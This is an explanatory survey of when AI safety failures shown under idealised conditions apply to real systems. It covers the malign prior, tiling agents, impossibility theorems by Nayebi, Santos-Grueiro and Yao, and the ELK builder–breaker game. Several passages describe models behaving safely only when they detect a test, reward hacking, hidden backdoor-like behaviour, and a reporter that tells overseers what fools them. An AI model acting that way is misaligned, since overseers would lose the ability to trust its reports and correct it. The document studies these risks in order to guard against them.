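Extra resources might strengthen the hazard as well as the safeguard. Suppose the company adds a checker, a second program that tries to block dangerous answers, and claims that it misses at most 3% of them. With today's computing power, it misses 2%. A critic calculates that if the assistant and the checker both had unlimited computing power, the checker would miss 10%, because the assistant would find ways to make dangerous answers look safe.

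The critic has not refuted the claim, because unlimited computing power in this case helps the assistant more than the checker and so makes the claim harder to defend. The critic should have given the extra power only to the checker. If the checker could still do everything it does now, but still missed 10% of dangerous answers from today's assistant, there would be an error in the calculation.

Some resources, like the reference sheet that could also help a poisoner, are hard to give to only one side. John Maxwell raised a related objection in the comments on Wentworth's post, that some failures don't appear in existing algorithms but might appear in the limit of more data and computing power. Such a failure is weak evidence against a claim about a current system, but much stronger evidence against a claim that a safety method will keep working as models grow, because that claim covers larger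 models. In that case, though, the extra resources make the test harder for the method to pass.

The relaxed-problem argument avoids this difficulty if designers control the resources, since they can keep the assistant small and use all the extra computing power for checking. But they don't control hostile users' resources. Giving those users unlimited computing power as well removes a constraint but adds an obstacle, so the new problem may be harder than the original. Wentworth writes that when a relaxed problem seems harder than the original, someone has made a mistake. In this case, the mistake would be calling the problem relaxed.

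### Can an idealisation create its own fault?

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, describes Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that needs unlimited computing power. The method considers every possible computer program that prints a string of symbols, and gives shorter programs exponentially more weight, regardless of running time. To predict what comes after 0101, it compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011.

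In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that these weights, known as the Solomonoff or universal prior, might be "malign". Suppose someone uses the method to predict what a person will type next. One program that predicts correctly simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and picks out the person. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours. If the third program is short enough, it will carry a lot of weight, and the inhabitants of that universe could influence people here by changing what their simulation predicts.

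Xu imagines a programming language in which people have to type every character ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write nearly any program is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and tell the computer to run it, which bypasses any security features of the original language. Similarly, the shortest way to make a prediction might be to simulate another universe.

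Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe that produces beings with goals. Describing the circumstances of an important decision made with the Solomonoff prior would take at least a million bytes. Every program that fits those circumstances has to be long, so Xu argues that including another universe adds comparatively little to its length. One objection is that the other universe's inhabitants would need a great deal of computing power to simulate ours and might prefer to use it for something else. Xu replies that some universes may have plenty to spare.

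Even if the best conceivable predictor could mislead its users, as the argument claims, a real one might not. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* traces the problem to a peculiarity of Solomonoff induction, which gives no special weight to the possibility that something inside the universe is making the prediction. A real predictor would have to use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply, and the post tentatively suggests that the prior isn't malign in practice.

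Others disagree about where the fault comes from. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* defends a more general version of the argument that doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether Christiano's original argument works at all.

One way to investigate whether a failure carries over is to restore the limits that the ideal case removed. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests considering only programs up to a fixed length and running time. The resulting predictor can run on a finite computer, and its total prediction error is still bounded. Another commenter objects that this bound wouldn't rule out a program that predicts well for years and then makes one false prediction at a critical moment. If that is right, the failure could survive in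 a finite system, although nobody has shown that it would.

Wentworth responds to this example by asking what else designers could do. If they can avoid the fault by not using Solomonoff induction, the problem is easy with unlimited resources. A malign prior would then refute the claim that this predictor is safe, but not the claim that a safe predictor is possible.

### Agents that must prove their successors safe

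The source of the fault is clearer in research on self-modifying agents. *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. The original agent needs some assurance that its successors will keep its goals. In early work on the problem, the hypothetical agents had unlimited time to search for proofs, so this assurance could be a formal proof.

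Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, the agent must prove statements of the form "if these axioms prove φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem implies that consistent axioms can prove such a statement only when they also prove φ. For example, if the axioms could prove "if these axioms prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", they would also prove that 0 = 1. So the agent can't approve the successor's reasoning in general without working out the successor's conclusions itself.

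*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't even affirm that its own reasoning was sound before the modification. This looks like a serious failure under generous conditions, since the agent has all the time it needs and makes no logical mistakes.

Limiting the agent's computing power doesn't remove the obstacle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends Löb's theorem to agents with limited memory and processing power. Changing how the agent reasons is more promising. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities (*Understanding Trust*, 2025). Armstrong didn't show that such agents could trust their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch some conditions under which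 agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) similarly observes that heuristic estimators, procedures that revise an estimate in response to arguments that fall short of proof, seem able to trust themselves. Even agents that use logic may be able to avoid the obstacle to self-trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and presents two altered logics that avoid the inconsistency.

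The original set-up therefore made the agent's task easier by giving it unlimited time to search for proofs, but harder by requiring it to prove everything. The relaxed-problem argument allows removing constraints, but not adding one at the same time. So the failure shows only that an agent restricted to proofs in a standard logic cannot fully trust an equally powerful successor.

Yudkowsky accepted that the obstacle might be an artefact of the logical set-up, but challenged anyone who thought so to show how probabilistic reasoning would resolve it. That seems reasonable, since an idealised failure is still useful if it shows designers which assumption they have to give up. A set-up can also be too idealised. An agent that could simulate its successor exactly would not need Löb's theorem or any general trust, but it would have to be bigger than its successor, so the set-up would exclude agents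 that want to build their equals.

### When fixing one defect makes things worse

Economists have a general reason to doubt monotonicity. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) illustrates it with someone who sets out to bake a chocolate cake but has no chocolate. They would get a better dessert by using another recipe or buying a cake than by following the rest of the recipe perfectly.

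Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theory of the second best in 1956. Under ideal conditions, an economy is efficient if it meets several requirements together, including that the price of each good equals the cost of producing one more unit. The theorem, as quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), is that if one requirement cannot be met, the others are in general "no longer desirable". Lancaster's example had one competitive industry, one monopoly that the government could not change and one monopoly that it could regulate. The best price for the regulated monopoly was above the cost of producing one more unit.

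Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, gives a numerical example with three goods, X, Y and Z, that consumers value equally. A 10% tax on Y, which the government can't remove, makes people buy too little Y compared with X and Z. A tax on Z corrects the balance between Y and Z but upsets the balance between X and Z, and the best compromise is a tax of 4.8%. If the tax on Z is below about 9.8%, abolishing it makes people worse off, even though abolishing both taxes would make them better off.

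Lipsey notes that the theory applies to any quantity someone is trying to maximise, so it applies to safety too. Suppose the health assistant misreads some of its sheets. When a question is clear, it always answers, and 3% of its answers are dangerous. When a question is vague, it refers half of the patients to a pharmacist and gives dangerous advice to 4% of the rest, or 2% of all patients with vague questions. If the tolerance is 2.5%, the assistant fails with clear questions and passes with vague ones. The testers thought that clear questions would help the claim, but vague questions made the assistant more cautious, which more than made up for its extra mistakes.

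Testers can't avoid the trouble seen in economics by making every condition ideal. That trouble arises from a defect that nobody can fix, and testers can't assume away defects in the assistant because those are what they are looking for. Even with perfect questions, perfect sheets and perfectly honest users, the assistant's tendency to misread sheets would remain, and it might do more harm than under ordinary conditions.

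Another possible reply is to presume that improvements help unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In 1977, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended a similar presumption for policymakers who have no idea whether a price is too high or too low once something has gone wrong elsewhere. If welfare falls more and more steeply as a price moves away from its best value, a step in the wrong direction lowers welfare more than an equal step in the right direction raises it. Ng concluded that such policymakers should stick to the ideal rules.

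Lipsey answers that the same reasoning applies wherever policymakers start, so it favours leaving things as they are, whether or not they are ideal. Ng's assumption about welfare also can't hold everywhere. Even an enormous tax on peanuts would not reduce a country's welfare to zero, so the losses must eventually level off. Lipsey admits that in the three-good example the curve changes shape only when the tax reaches about 106%, too high to matter in practice. The objection to presuming that ideal rules are best is stronger, because real economies never start out ideal.

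Lipsey does think economists can answer narrower questions, such as where to build a bridge to reduce congestion. Whether an accurate sheet helps this assistant with dosing questions is similarly narrow, and the company can find out by running the same questions with and without the sheet. The relaxed-problem argument is even safer. If vagueness helps only because it leads to referrals, the company could build an assistant that also refers half of its clear questions, which would cut the rate of dangerous answers from 3% to 1.5%.

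### How to check a particular argument

A reviewer who reads that a system failed under ideal conditions can ask several questions before accepting that it will also fail in practice:

- Does the conclusion concern one system or everything that anyone could build? A single failure can refute the claim for one system, but ruling out every design takes a proof.
- Does each generous condition help only the safeguard? If it could also help an attacker, or the system that the safeguard is meant to control, the reviewer should ask for the same analysis with the hazard held fixed.
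- Is ordinary use at least as difficult in every respect? A single harsh condition in the test could account for the failure.
- Has the idealisation added a restriction, such as a ban on reasoning with probabilities? If so, the failure may disappear when designers are free to do something else.
- Does the failure persist as the conditions become more realistic? Testers can remove the generous conditions one at a time and then in combination, since two of them may interact.

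For the health assistant, the testers might take 1,000 clear questions and ask each one again without the patient's weight. If the rate of dangerous answers rises from 5% to 8%, they have some evidence that monotonicity holds for missing weights. If the rate falls to 2% because the assistant refers more patients to a pharmacist, they can no longer treat 5% as a lower limit for ordinary use.

Rejecting the claim may not require monotonicity, however. Suppose 30% of real questions are as clear as the ones in the test and come with the right sheet. If the assistant answers 5% of those dangerously, those dangerous answers make up 1.5% of all its answers. That exceeds a tolerance of 1%, so the assistant is unsafe even if it handles every other question perfectly.

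## What do impossibility theorems rule out even for ideal agents?

Ruling out every possible design requires a proof, and several researchers have offered impossibility proofs about AI alignment. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) examines how much information people and AI systems would have to exchange before they agreed on what they want. The main proof assumes that both are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so limits on either can't explain how much information they must exchange.

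### A model of agreement

In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some AI, have M objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of a task between 0 and 1. For the health assistant, a state would include everything about the patient and the answer that might matter, and one objective might score the answer's safety. Each agent starts with its own prior over the states and some private information. The agents then broadcast messages, and each message lets the others rule out some states. They have agreed once any two agents' expected scores on each objective differ by at most a tolerance ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

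Nayebi calls this a best case because the agents are fully rational, have all the computing power they need, receive every message intact and face no adversary. Nayebi argues that if agreement is inefficient even for these agents, it can only be less efficient for real people and AI systems. In a talk on the paper, Nayebi said designers should therefore avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient in the ideal setting.

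The main result is a lower bound. For some tasks, the agents must exchange on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits or more, whatever procedure they follow. ("On the order of" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.)

For 100 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives 100 × 10² × log₂(100), or about 66,000 bits, ignoring the constant factor. That is about 8 kilobytes, or a few pages of plain text. A million objectives would take about 83 megabytes, which a phone can download in seconds. Making the tolerance ten thousand times stricter would only triple these figures.

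The amount of communication required becomes impractical only when there are extremely many objectives or agents. Nayebi's example is a separate objective for every state. If 300 yes-or-no facts about a patient matter, there are 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and nobody could exchange even one bit about each.

### Where the bound comes from

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves the bound with a simple task. Each agent privately learns a random number between 0 and ½, and the objective is the total of all the numbers. For two agents to agree on the total to within 0.01, each has to learn the other's number about that precisely, which takes roughly six bits. The proof adds up these bits over every pair of agents, and the number of pairs among N agents grows with N².

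This last step seems to count some messages several times. If each of ten agents broadcasts six bits, everyone can place every number within an interval of width 1/128, and any two estimates of the total will differ by less than 0.01. That takes 60 bits, while counting six bits for each of the 45 pairs gives 270. For this task, the number of bits grows with N rather than N², though some other task might still require N² growth.

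The difference is small for ten agents but large for everyone on Earth. With eight billion agents and 100 objectives, the N² formula gives about five billion terabytes. Replacing N² with N gives less than one terabyte, which fits on a laptop.

Nayebi also plays down the N² factor, but for a different reason. In *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, Nayebi points out that people mostly need AI systems to agree with them, not with each other, which reduces N² to N. Nayebi therefore regards the number of objectives as the more fundamental bottleneck.

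### Ideal agents and hand-picked tasks

The theorem concerns best-case agents facing worst-case tasks. It states that "there exist functions", sets of states and priors for which every procedure is inefficient. It therefore refutes the claim that ideal agents could efficiently agree on any M objectives, but not the claim that they could efficiently agree on the objectives people actually have.

A proof that no method works on every input doesn't rule out a method that works well on common inputs. For example, no program can shrink every file without losing information, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Compression programs still work well on ordinary text because it is full of repetition and common words.

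Human values may have a similar structure. In Nayebi's proof, each objective depends on its own set of random numbers, so agreeing on one objective doesn't help with agreeing on the next. Real objectives, however, overlap. An assistant that has learned which answers patients consider honest has probably also learned something about which ones they consider helpful. In the extreme case, where all the objectives are identical, agreeing on a hundred of them is no harder than agreeing on one.

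Nayebi argues that human values resemble the hard case, since people may agree about some situations and disagree about others, which splits one value into many. This is a good reason to expect more objectives than a short list of virtues would include. But it doesn't show that there are exponentially many, and the bound is mild unless there are.

A commenter on Nayebi's summary raised another possibility, that a model might learn nearly all of human values from its training text, so that people need only point it to the right part of what it knows. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the bits come from, including training. The commenter answered that training on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) already supplies about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. Both seem right. The bound does apply to training, but if we ignore the constant, 10¹⁵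 bits would be enough for over a trillion objectives with ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01. It's unclear how many of those bits are about human values.

Agreement also differs from safety. Nayebi deliberately defines safety relative to what people want, and accepts that some tasks, such as running a nuclear power plant, need much closer agreement than others, such as making a sandwich. An assistant that sent every difficult question to a pharmacist could be safe while disagreeing with its users about a great deal.

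### Large state spaces and limited agents

A stronger bound also depends on D, the number of states. It is on the order of M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. It applies to agents that first construct a common prior in a particular way and then update so that each bit shifts the odds by at most a fixed factor.

Suppose a task depends on 40 yes-or-no facts about a patient, so D is 2^40, or about a trillion. If ν is 0.1, one person and one assistant would have to exchange about 55 gigabytes to agree on a single objective, again ignoring the constant. Each extra fact would double that amount.

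Most of that communication is needed because the agents have different priors. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents with a common prior need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. Nayebi drops the common prior because a person and an AI system are unlikely to share one. That's reasonable, but it makes the agents' task harder, so in this respect the model is not a best case.

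Perfect rationality can be a handicap here too, because less rational agents might sometimes reach agreement after exchanging fewer bits. That would contradict the monotonicity that Nayebi's argument assumes. An assistant that simply adopted the person's estimate would agree with the person after about seven bits, however different their priors were. A rational agent in Nayebi's model can't do this, because it has to weigh what it hears against its own prior. Deferring also has drawbacks, since someone has to supply an estimate for each decision and the estimate may be wrong.

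For two agents with limited computing power, one objective, a common prior and very loose tolerances, Nayebi calculates an upper bound on the number of steps that is itself a number with about 19 trillion digits. A particular procedure is guaranteed to finish within that many steps, but a better one might need far fewer.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound for limited agents that learn about each other by sampling. If two agents' priors differ only about one rare state, which has probability ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples to find the difference, just as testers need many questions to find a rare failure. If ν shrinks exponentially as D grows, the number of samples needed grows exponentially.

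Nayebi concludes from this bound that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", where reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. The bound does show that limited sampling can't guarantee correct behaviour in every rare state. But to show that a system would exploit the states its overseers missed, we must also assume that its training or its own search would lead it to those states.

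The rare state also has to matter a lot. When scores run from 0 to 1, disagreement about a one-in-a-million state can change the average score by at most one millionth. If that state is a catastrophe, the average is the wrong measure. Nayebi therefore recommends that overseers focus on the states where failure would be most dangerous.

### Can tests single out an aligned model?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes things easy for the people running the tests. They can record the model's behaviour perfectly, repeat each test as often as they like and analyse the results by any method. The theorem makes three assumptions:

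1. The tests cover a finite set of interactions.
2. A model's behaviour may depend on clues about whether it is in a test.
3. Two possible models behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no analysis of the test results can distinguish the two models, because any given set of results is equally likely from either one. More data of the same kind can't change this, though it would tighten the upper bound on a failure rate.

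One of Santos-Grueiro's examples is a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in actual use do. One version avoids the lava with or without guardrails, another needs them to find its way, and a third treats them as a sign of the test conditions and takes a risky shortcut when they are missing. All three would behave safely in the tests.

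Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave this way using only ordinary supervised training. The model complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the same intent was only implicit.

The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. That assumption is easy to accept for a flexible model and a finite set of tests. The second assumption isn't strictly necessary, because two models could differ on untested questions even if neither could detect a test. But it gives a reason to expect a systematic difference, and it means that choosing better questions won't be enough if something else reveals the test.

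The theorem refutes the claim that passing a given set of tests proves a model aligned everywhere. Santos-Grueiro emphasises that the tests still have value. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that its model is always safe, a 10% chance that it is safe only in tests and a 30% chance that it is unsafe in a way the tests would certainly catch. If the model passes, these probabilities become about 86%, 14% and zero. The company has good reason to be more confident that the model is always safe, but this is still only six times as likely as the model being safe only in tests, and further passes won't change that ratio.

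The paper also bounds how far behaviour can change between tests and ordinary use. If the model's inputs give it I bits of information about whether it is in a test, the probability of any kind of output can differ by at most √(2I) between the two settings. To guarantee that the probability of a dangerous answer is at most 1 in 10,000 higher in use than in tests, the bound requires I to be no more than five billionths of a bit. Everything the model sees counts towards I, so it also leaks information if patients write vaguer questions than testers do. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) uses the same idea to describe the problem, but doesn't claim that anyone can measure or eliminate such leaks in practice.

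### Is it too hard to check that a system is safe?

Yao (2025) claims much more in *The Alignment Trap*, giving five separate arguments that AI cannot be both safe and highly capable. The strongest part is a proof that checking a system's safety is coNP-complete. A problem in the class coNP is a yes-or-no question for which a "no" can be established by a single counterexample that is quick to check. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no fast method solves every case of any of them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

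Yao's proof turns a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a program that takes m bits as input. The program gives a safe output if those bits make the formula true and an unsafe output otherwise, so it is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. A fast method for checking the safety of every program would therefore also determine whether any formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

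The proof assumes that the checker can inspect the whole program and recognise an unsafe output immediately. Reviewers of real AI systems have neither advantage. Even with both, no fast method can decide, for every possible system, whether it is ever unsafe. This result depends on requiring the method to cover all possible systems and everything each one might do over time.

Yao extends the proof to claims that allow some failures, but only at rates below 2⁻ᵐ, the failure rate of a program with m-bit inputs if just one input is unsafe. Yao also argues that society will demand failure rates of one in a billion from powerful AI, and that this makes checking intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But the range of rates that the proof covers shrinks as systems become more complex. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29, and a computer could try every input to such a program,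 since there are at most about 540 million. For a program with 300-bit inputs, the proof covers only rates below about 1 in 10⁹⁰.

Computer scientists often accept methods that are slow in the worst case because they are fast on typical cases. Yao replies that a capable AI system with the wrong aims would look for the unusual situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to consider the worst inputs to a given system. But the proof also relies on the worst possible systems, including programs built from difficult logical formulas, and a developer only has to check its own system.

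This answer is less comforting if someone may have designed the system to hide something. Yao describes a program whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that finding the behaviour would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. A reviewer who doesn't trust the developer can't assume the system is typical.

Another of the five arguments is much weaker. Yao claims that the robustly safe settings of a neural network have zero volume in the space of all its settings, so a random choice would have no chance of hitting one. The proof slightly adjusts a safe network to reduce its safety margin, the distance between its behaviour and the nearest unsafe behaviour. But the margin changes continuously, as Yao notes in the proof. If a network has more margin than it needs, every sufficiently small adjustment leaves it safe, so the region of safe settings around it has a volume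 greater than zero.

Yao's own simulation also suggests that safe policies are rare, but not that rare. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the 1% threshold. Yao's argument that training will almost never reach a safe policy assumes that the safe set is even thinner than zero volume requires, so it fails for the same reason.

### How could a developer answer such a theorem?

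A developer can accept a theorem and narrow its safety claim. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* reports a related result from a second paper by Nayebi, that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary and possibly hacked agent will ever do something catastrophic. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide whether any given program ever stops. But Nayebi shows that people can efficiently audit behaviour over a limited number of steps, comparable to tests a few thousand tokens long. The health company could therefore claim that its assistant is safe in conversations of limited length, rather than forever, and repeat the audit regularly.

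Nayebi favours limiting the objectives. A coding assistant, for example, needs to write working, well-documented code but doesn't need a complete theory of morality. For more general use, Nayebi proposes corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's version has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. For one person and one AI system with a tolerance of 0.01, the basic formula gives about 130 bits.

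A commenter objected that a system with strict priorities would in practice consider only the first, because it could always do something to make that objective slightly more certain. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives are checks on the system's next step and don't depend on long-range predictions, so the system can satisfy them and move on to its task. The commenter accepted this as mathematics but doubted that anyone knew how to build a real AI system that looked only one step ahead on safety while planning further ahead for its task. A short list of objectives also doesn't solve the problem of large state spaces, since someone still has to find the rare states in which the system would misjudge, say, whether an effect is irreversible.

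A developer can also reject the premise that the system to be checked is arbitrary. Yao's proof depends on that premise, so the health company could build a system that is easy to check. It might add a short program that compares every recommended dose with the limit on the reference sheet and blocks anything higher. A reviewer could verify that program in an afternoon, though the sheet would still have to be correct.

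The obvious premise to reject in Santos-Grueiro's theorem is that the evaluators see only the model's behaviour. They might also examine its internal workings, but Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody has yet established which internal features reliably indicate alignment. The company could instead try to make its tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, for example by drawing the questions from real conversations. To check this, it could train a separate program to tell the two apart. If that program did better than chance, the tests would still be distinguishable. Even if it didn't, a more capable model might notice a difference that the program had missed.

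## How do researchers search for counterexamples to alignment proposals?

Many proposals for aligning AI systems are too loosely specified for anyone to prove a theorem about them, but researchers can still look for a counterexample to each one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, treat the search as a game between a builder and a breaker. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that Paul Christiano founded. A round goes as follows:

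1. The builder proposes a way to train an AI system.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which includes how the system reasons and how people judge its answers.
3. The builder describes how the trained system should behave in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad system that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder can ask for more detail and argue that the breaker's story is implausible or contradicts itself.

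If the breaker's story of how a method fails holds up, the builder needs a new method; otherwise, the breaker needs a new story. The game ends when nobody can break a method, which is then ready for practical tests, or when every method anyone can think of fails in the same case.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

The main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and more locks, arms and other devices than people can coordinate, so an AI system controls them. The system's predictor, a neural network, takes the camera's recent video and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating.

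Some plans only look good. For example, a thief could put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, then steal the diamond. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor must account for the screen, so in some sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

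The builder first proposes adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can't correctly label videos that fool them, so they train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes that a reporter trained to answer correctly in easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones.

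For the test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities for each dependence. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

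Training could then produce either of two reporters. The honest one, the direct translator, searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and puts its location into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

Suppose there are 10,000 training cases. The diamond stays put in 9,000 of them, and in the other 1,000 a thief takes it in full view of the camera. People label every case correctly. The direct translator matches every label because it reports where the diamond is. The human simulator does too, because it reports what people would believe, and here people are right. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. The two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss, and their losses would still be equal after another million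 easy cases.

When a better thief uses the screen, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe. If training has produced the human simulator, the reporter is useless, because its reports will be wrong whenever a plan fools people.

This doesn't show that training will produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. But the builder needs a reason to expect the direct translator, and the training data doesn't provide one.

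"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts only clear-cut failures as counterexamples. The system has to understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and have the information that shows the answer is wrong. A thief quickly swapping a diamond for a fake is a clear case, but a thief replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years isn't, since people might disagree about whether the original diamond was still there.

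### Which assumptions help the builder?

The most generous assumption is that the labels contain no errors. Suppose a trick of the light led people to mislabel 100 of the 10,000 cases. The human simulator would make the same mistakes and so match every label, while the direct translator would disagree with 1% of them. Training would favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues set such errors aside because there are plausible ways to reduce them and the problem is already hard without them.

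The tidy Bayes nets are also a generous assumption, because they make it clear what an honest reporter would do. Later rounds add the assumption that people have AI assistants that explain their findings honestly, although nobody yet knows how to guarantee that honesty.

When two reporters have the same loss, the breaker can assume that training finds the bad one. The breaker can also choose how large and strange the predictor is. Unbounded analysis gives designers unlimited computing power, but the builder can use only a little more than it would take to train the system without safeguards.

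The counterexample therefore shows that training on easy questions does not always produce an honest reporter, even if the labels are perfect. It provides little evidence about how often such training would work.

### What else can the builder try?

The builder could have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits weakness 9, and an observer who checks only 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, which raises its loss. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100. This reporter does as well as the direct translator in training, but it would still miss an attack that used physics no human knows.

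Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones. But a bigger predictor may need a longer dictionary, and the model of people stays the same size. Suppose the model of people takes a million numbers to write down, and the dictionary takes one number for every thousand variables in the predictor. The penalty then favours the direct translator only until the predictor has a billion variables.

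The authors found it harder to find a counterexample to a penalty on computing time, because the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has done. They thought a clever choice of training data might make this approach succeed, and left the question for further research.

People could also look inside the predictor. Santos-Grueiro's theorem is about behavioural tests, so it doesn't rule this out. If one neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, they could read that neuron. But if the answer is a complicated function of millions of neurons, there may be many ways to read them, including some that only reproduce what people already believe. Choosing the correct reading is then much the same problem as choosing the honest reporter.

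### Does a simplified world count?

Christiano and colleagues argue that the test case is relevant even though real neural networks don't reason with one tidy Bayes net, because the builder is looking for a method that works whatever the predictor learns. A predictor that uses a Bayes net is logically and physically possible, so a method that fails with one doesn't meet that standard.

Showing that the method would fail for a messy, realistic system requires a further argument. The authors expect such a system to use something like a Bayes net for some of its reasoning, so a method would have to handle that too. They also think it would be strange for a method to work only if the system is messy. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, adds having seen no proposal that uses complexity to its advantage. A bigger and messier model is more likely to have some neurons that people can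 understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout.

These are reasonable grounds for expecting monotonicity, though they don't prove it. Messiness could also delay a failure. Christiano and colleagues describe a method that fails at a billion parameters (learned numbers) in a tidy predictor but at a trillion in a messy one. That delay would matter a great deal to a company training a model with 100 billion parameters.

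### When a failure story is impossible

The ELK game is a special case of Christiano's general approach to research, in which he alternates between thinking of an alignment method and a plausible story about how it fails. A method fails if it could produce a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction, or if it is too inefficient to compete with ordinary training. The story can be unlikely, but it has to be consistent with itself and with what we know about the world. Researchers can check this by adding details.

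One of Christiano's stories was about imitative generalization, a proposal to search only for models of the world that people can understand and use to make predictions themselves. In the story, the search finds a model that simulates the world atom by atom. The computer that holds the training data is made of atoms too, so people can predict the data by reading it off the simulated computer. Facts about how atoms make up people or diamonds wouldn't improve these predictions and would complicate the model, so the search leaves them out. The resulting model predicts the data very well but doesn't help people tell whether anyone is in danger.

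Christiano then noticed that this was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. The model would have to represent some parts of the world in less detail. But the concepts it used for those parts could still be very different from human ones, and nothing would lead the search to include the connections between them. Christiano concluded that the repaired story could probably happen and went back to improving the proposal.

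A commenter asked why people wouldn't notice that the model was useless for predicting anything they cared about and tell the search to find another. They might, but if the search never found a usable model, the proposal would fail by Christiano's standard because it couldn't compete.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a more general difficulty in the comments on *My research methodology*. One story seems to fit every alignment method: the designers overlooked some situation, the system learned a rule that doesn't work there, and the situation arose. Christiano replied that a story should also explain what the system learned and why that leads to disaster, but agreed that deciding when a story has enough detail takes judgement. Shah still didn't feel able to apply Christiano's methodology. A failure story is therefore harder to check than the six-tablet answer, so it is weaker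 evidence.

### Is it reasonable to assume the worst?

People often object that such counterexamples are far-fetched. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) argues that the right reply depends on why someone is assuming the worst. If an AI system is searching for ways to get past its overseers, even very rare opportunities matter, because the search may find them. Without a search for the bad outcome, the concern depends on how common that outcome is.

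The SmartVault system searches for the plan that looks best to people, so it may well choose one that fools them, even if only one plan in a million would. But the training process isn't a search for a human simulator. If it produced one only once in a thousand attempts, the risk of getting one would be 0.1%, however dangerous a human simulator might be. The breaker's assumption about plans is therefore much easier to defend as a forecast than the assumption about training.

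Shlegeris also points out that people can assume the worst without predicting it. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though usually nobody does, because a method that is secure under this assumption will also work in easier conditions. Christiano and colleagues likewise assume the worst because they worry that a method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, before anyone can replace it. They can also test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to try one in software.

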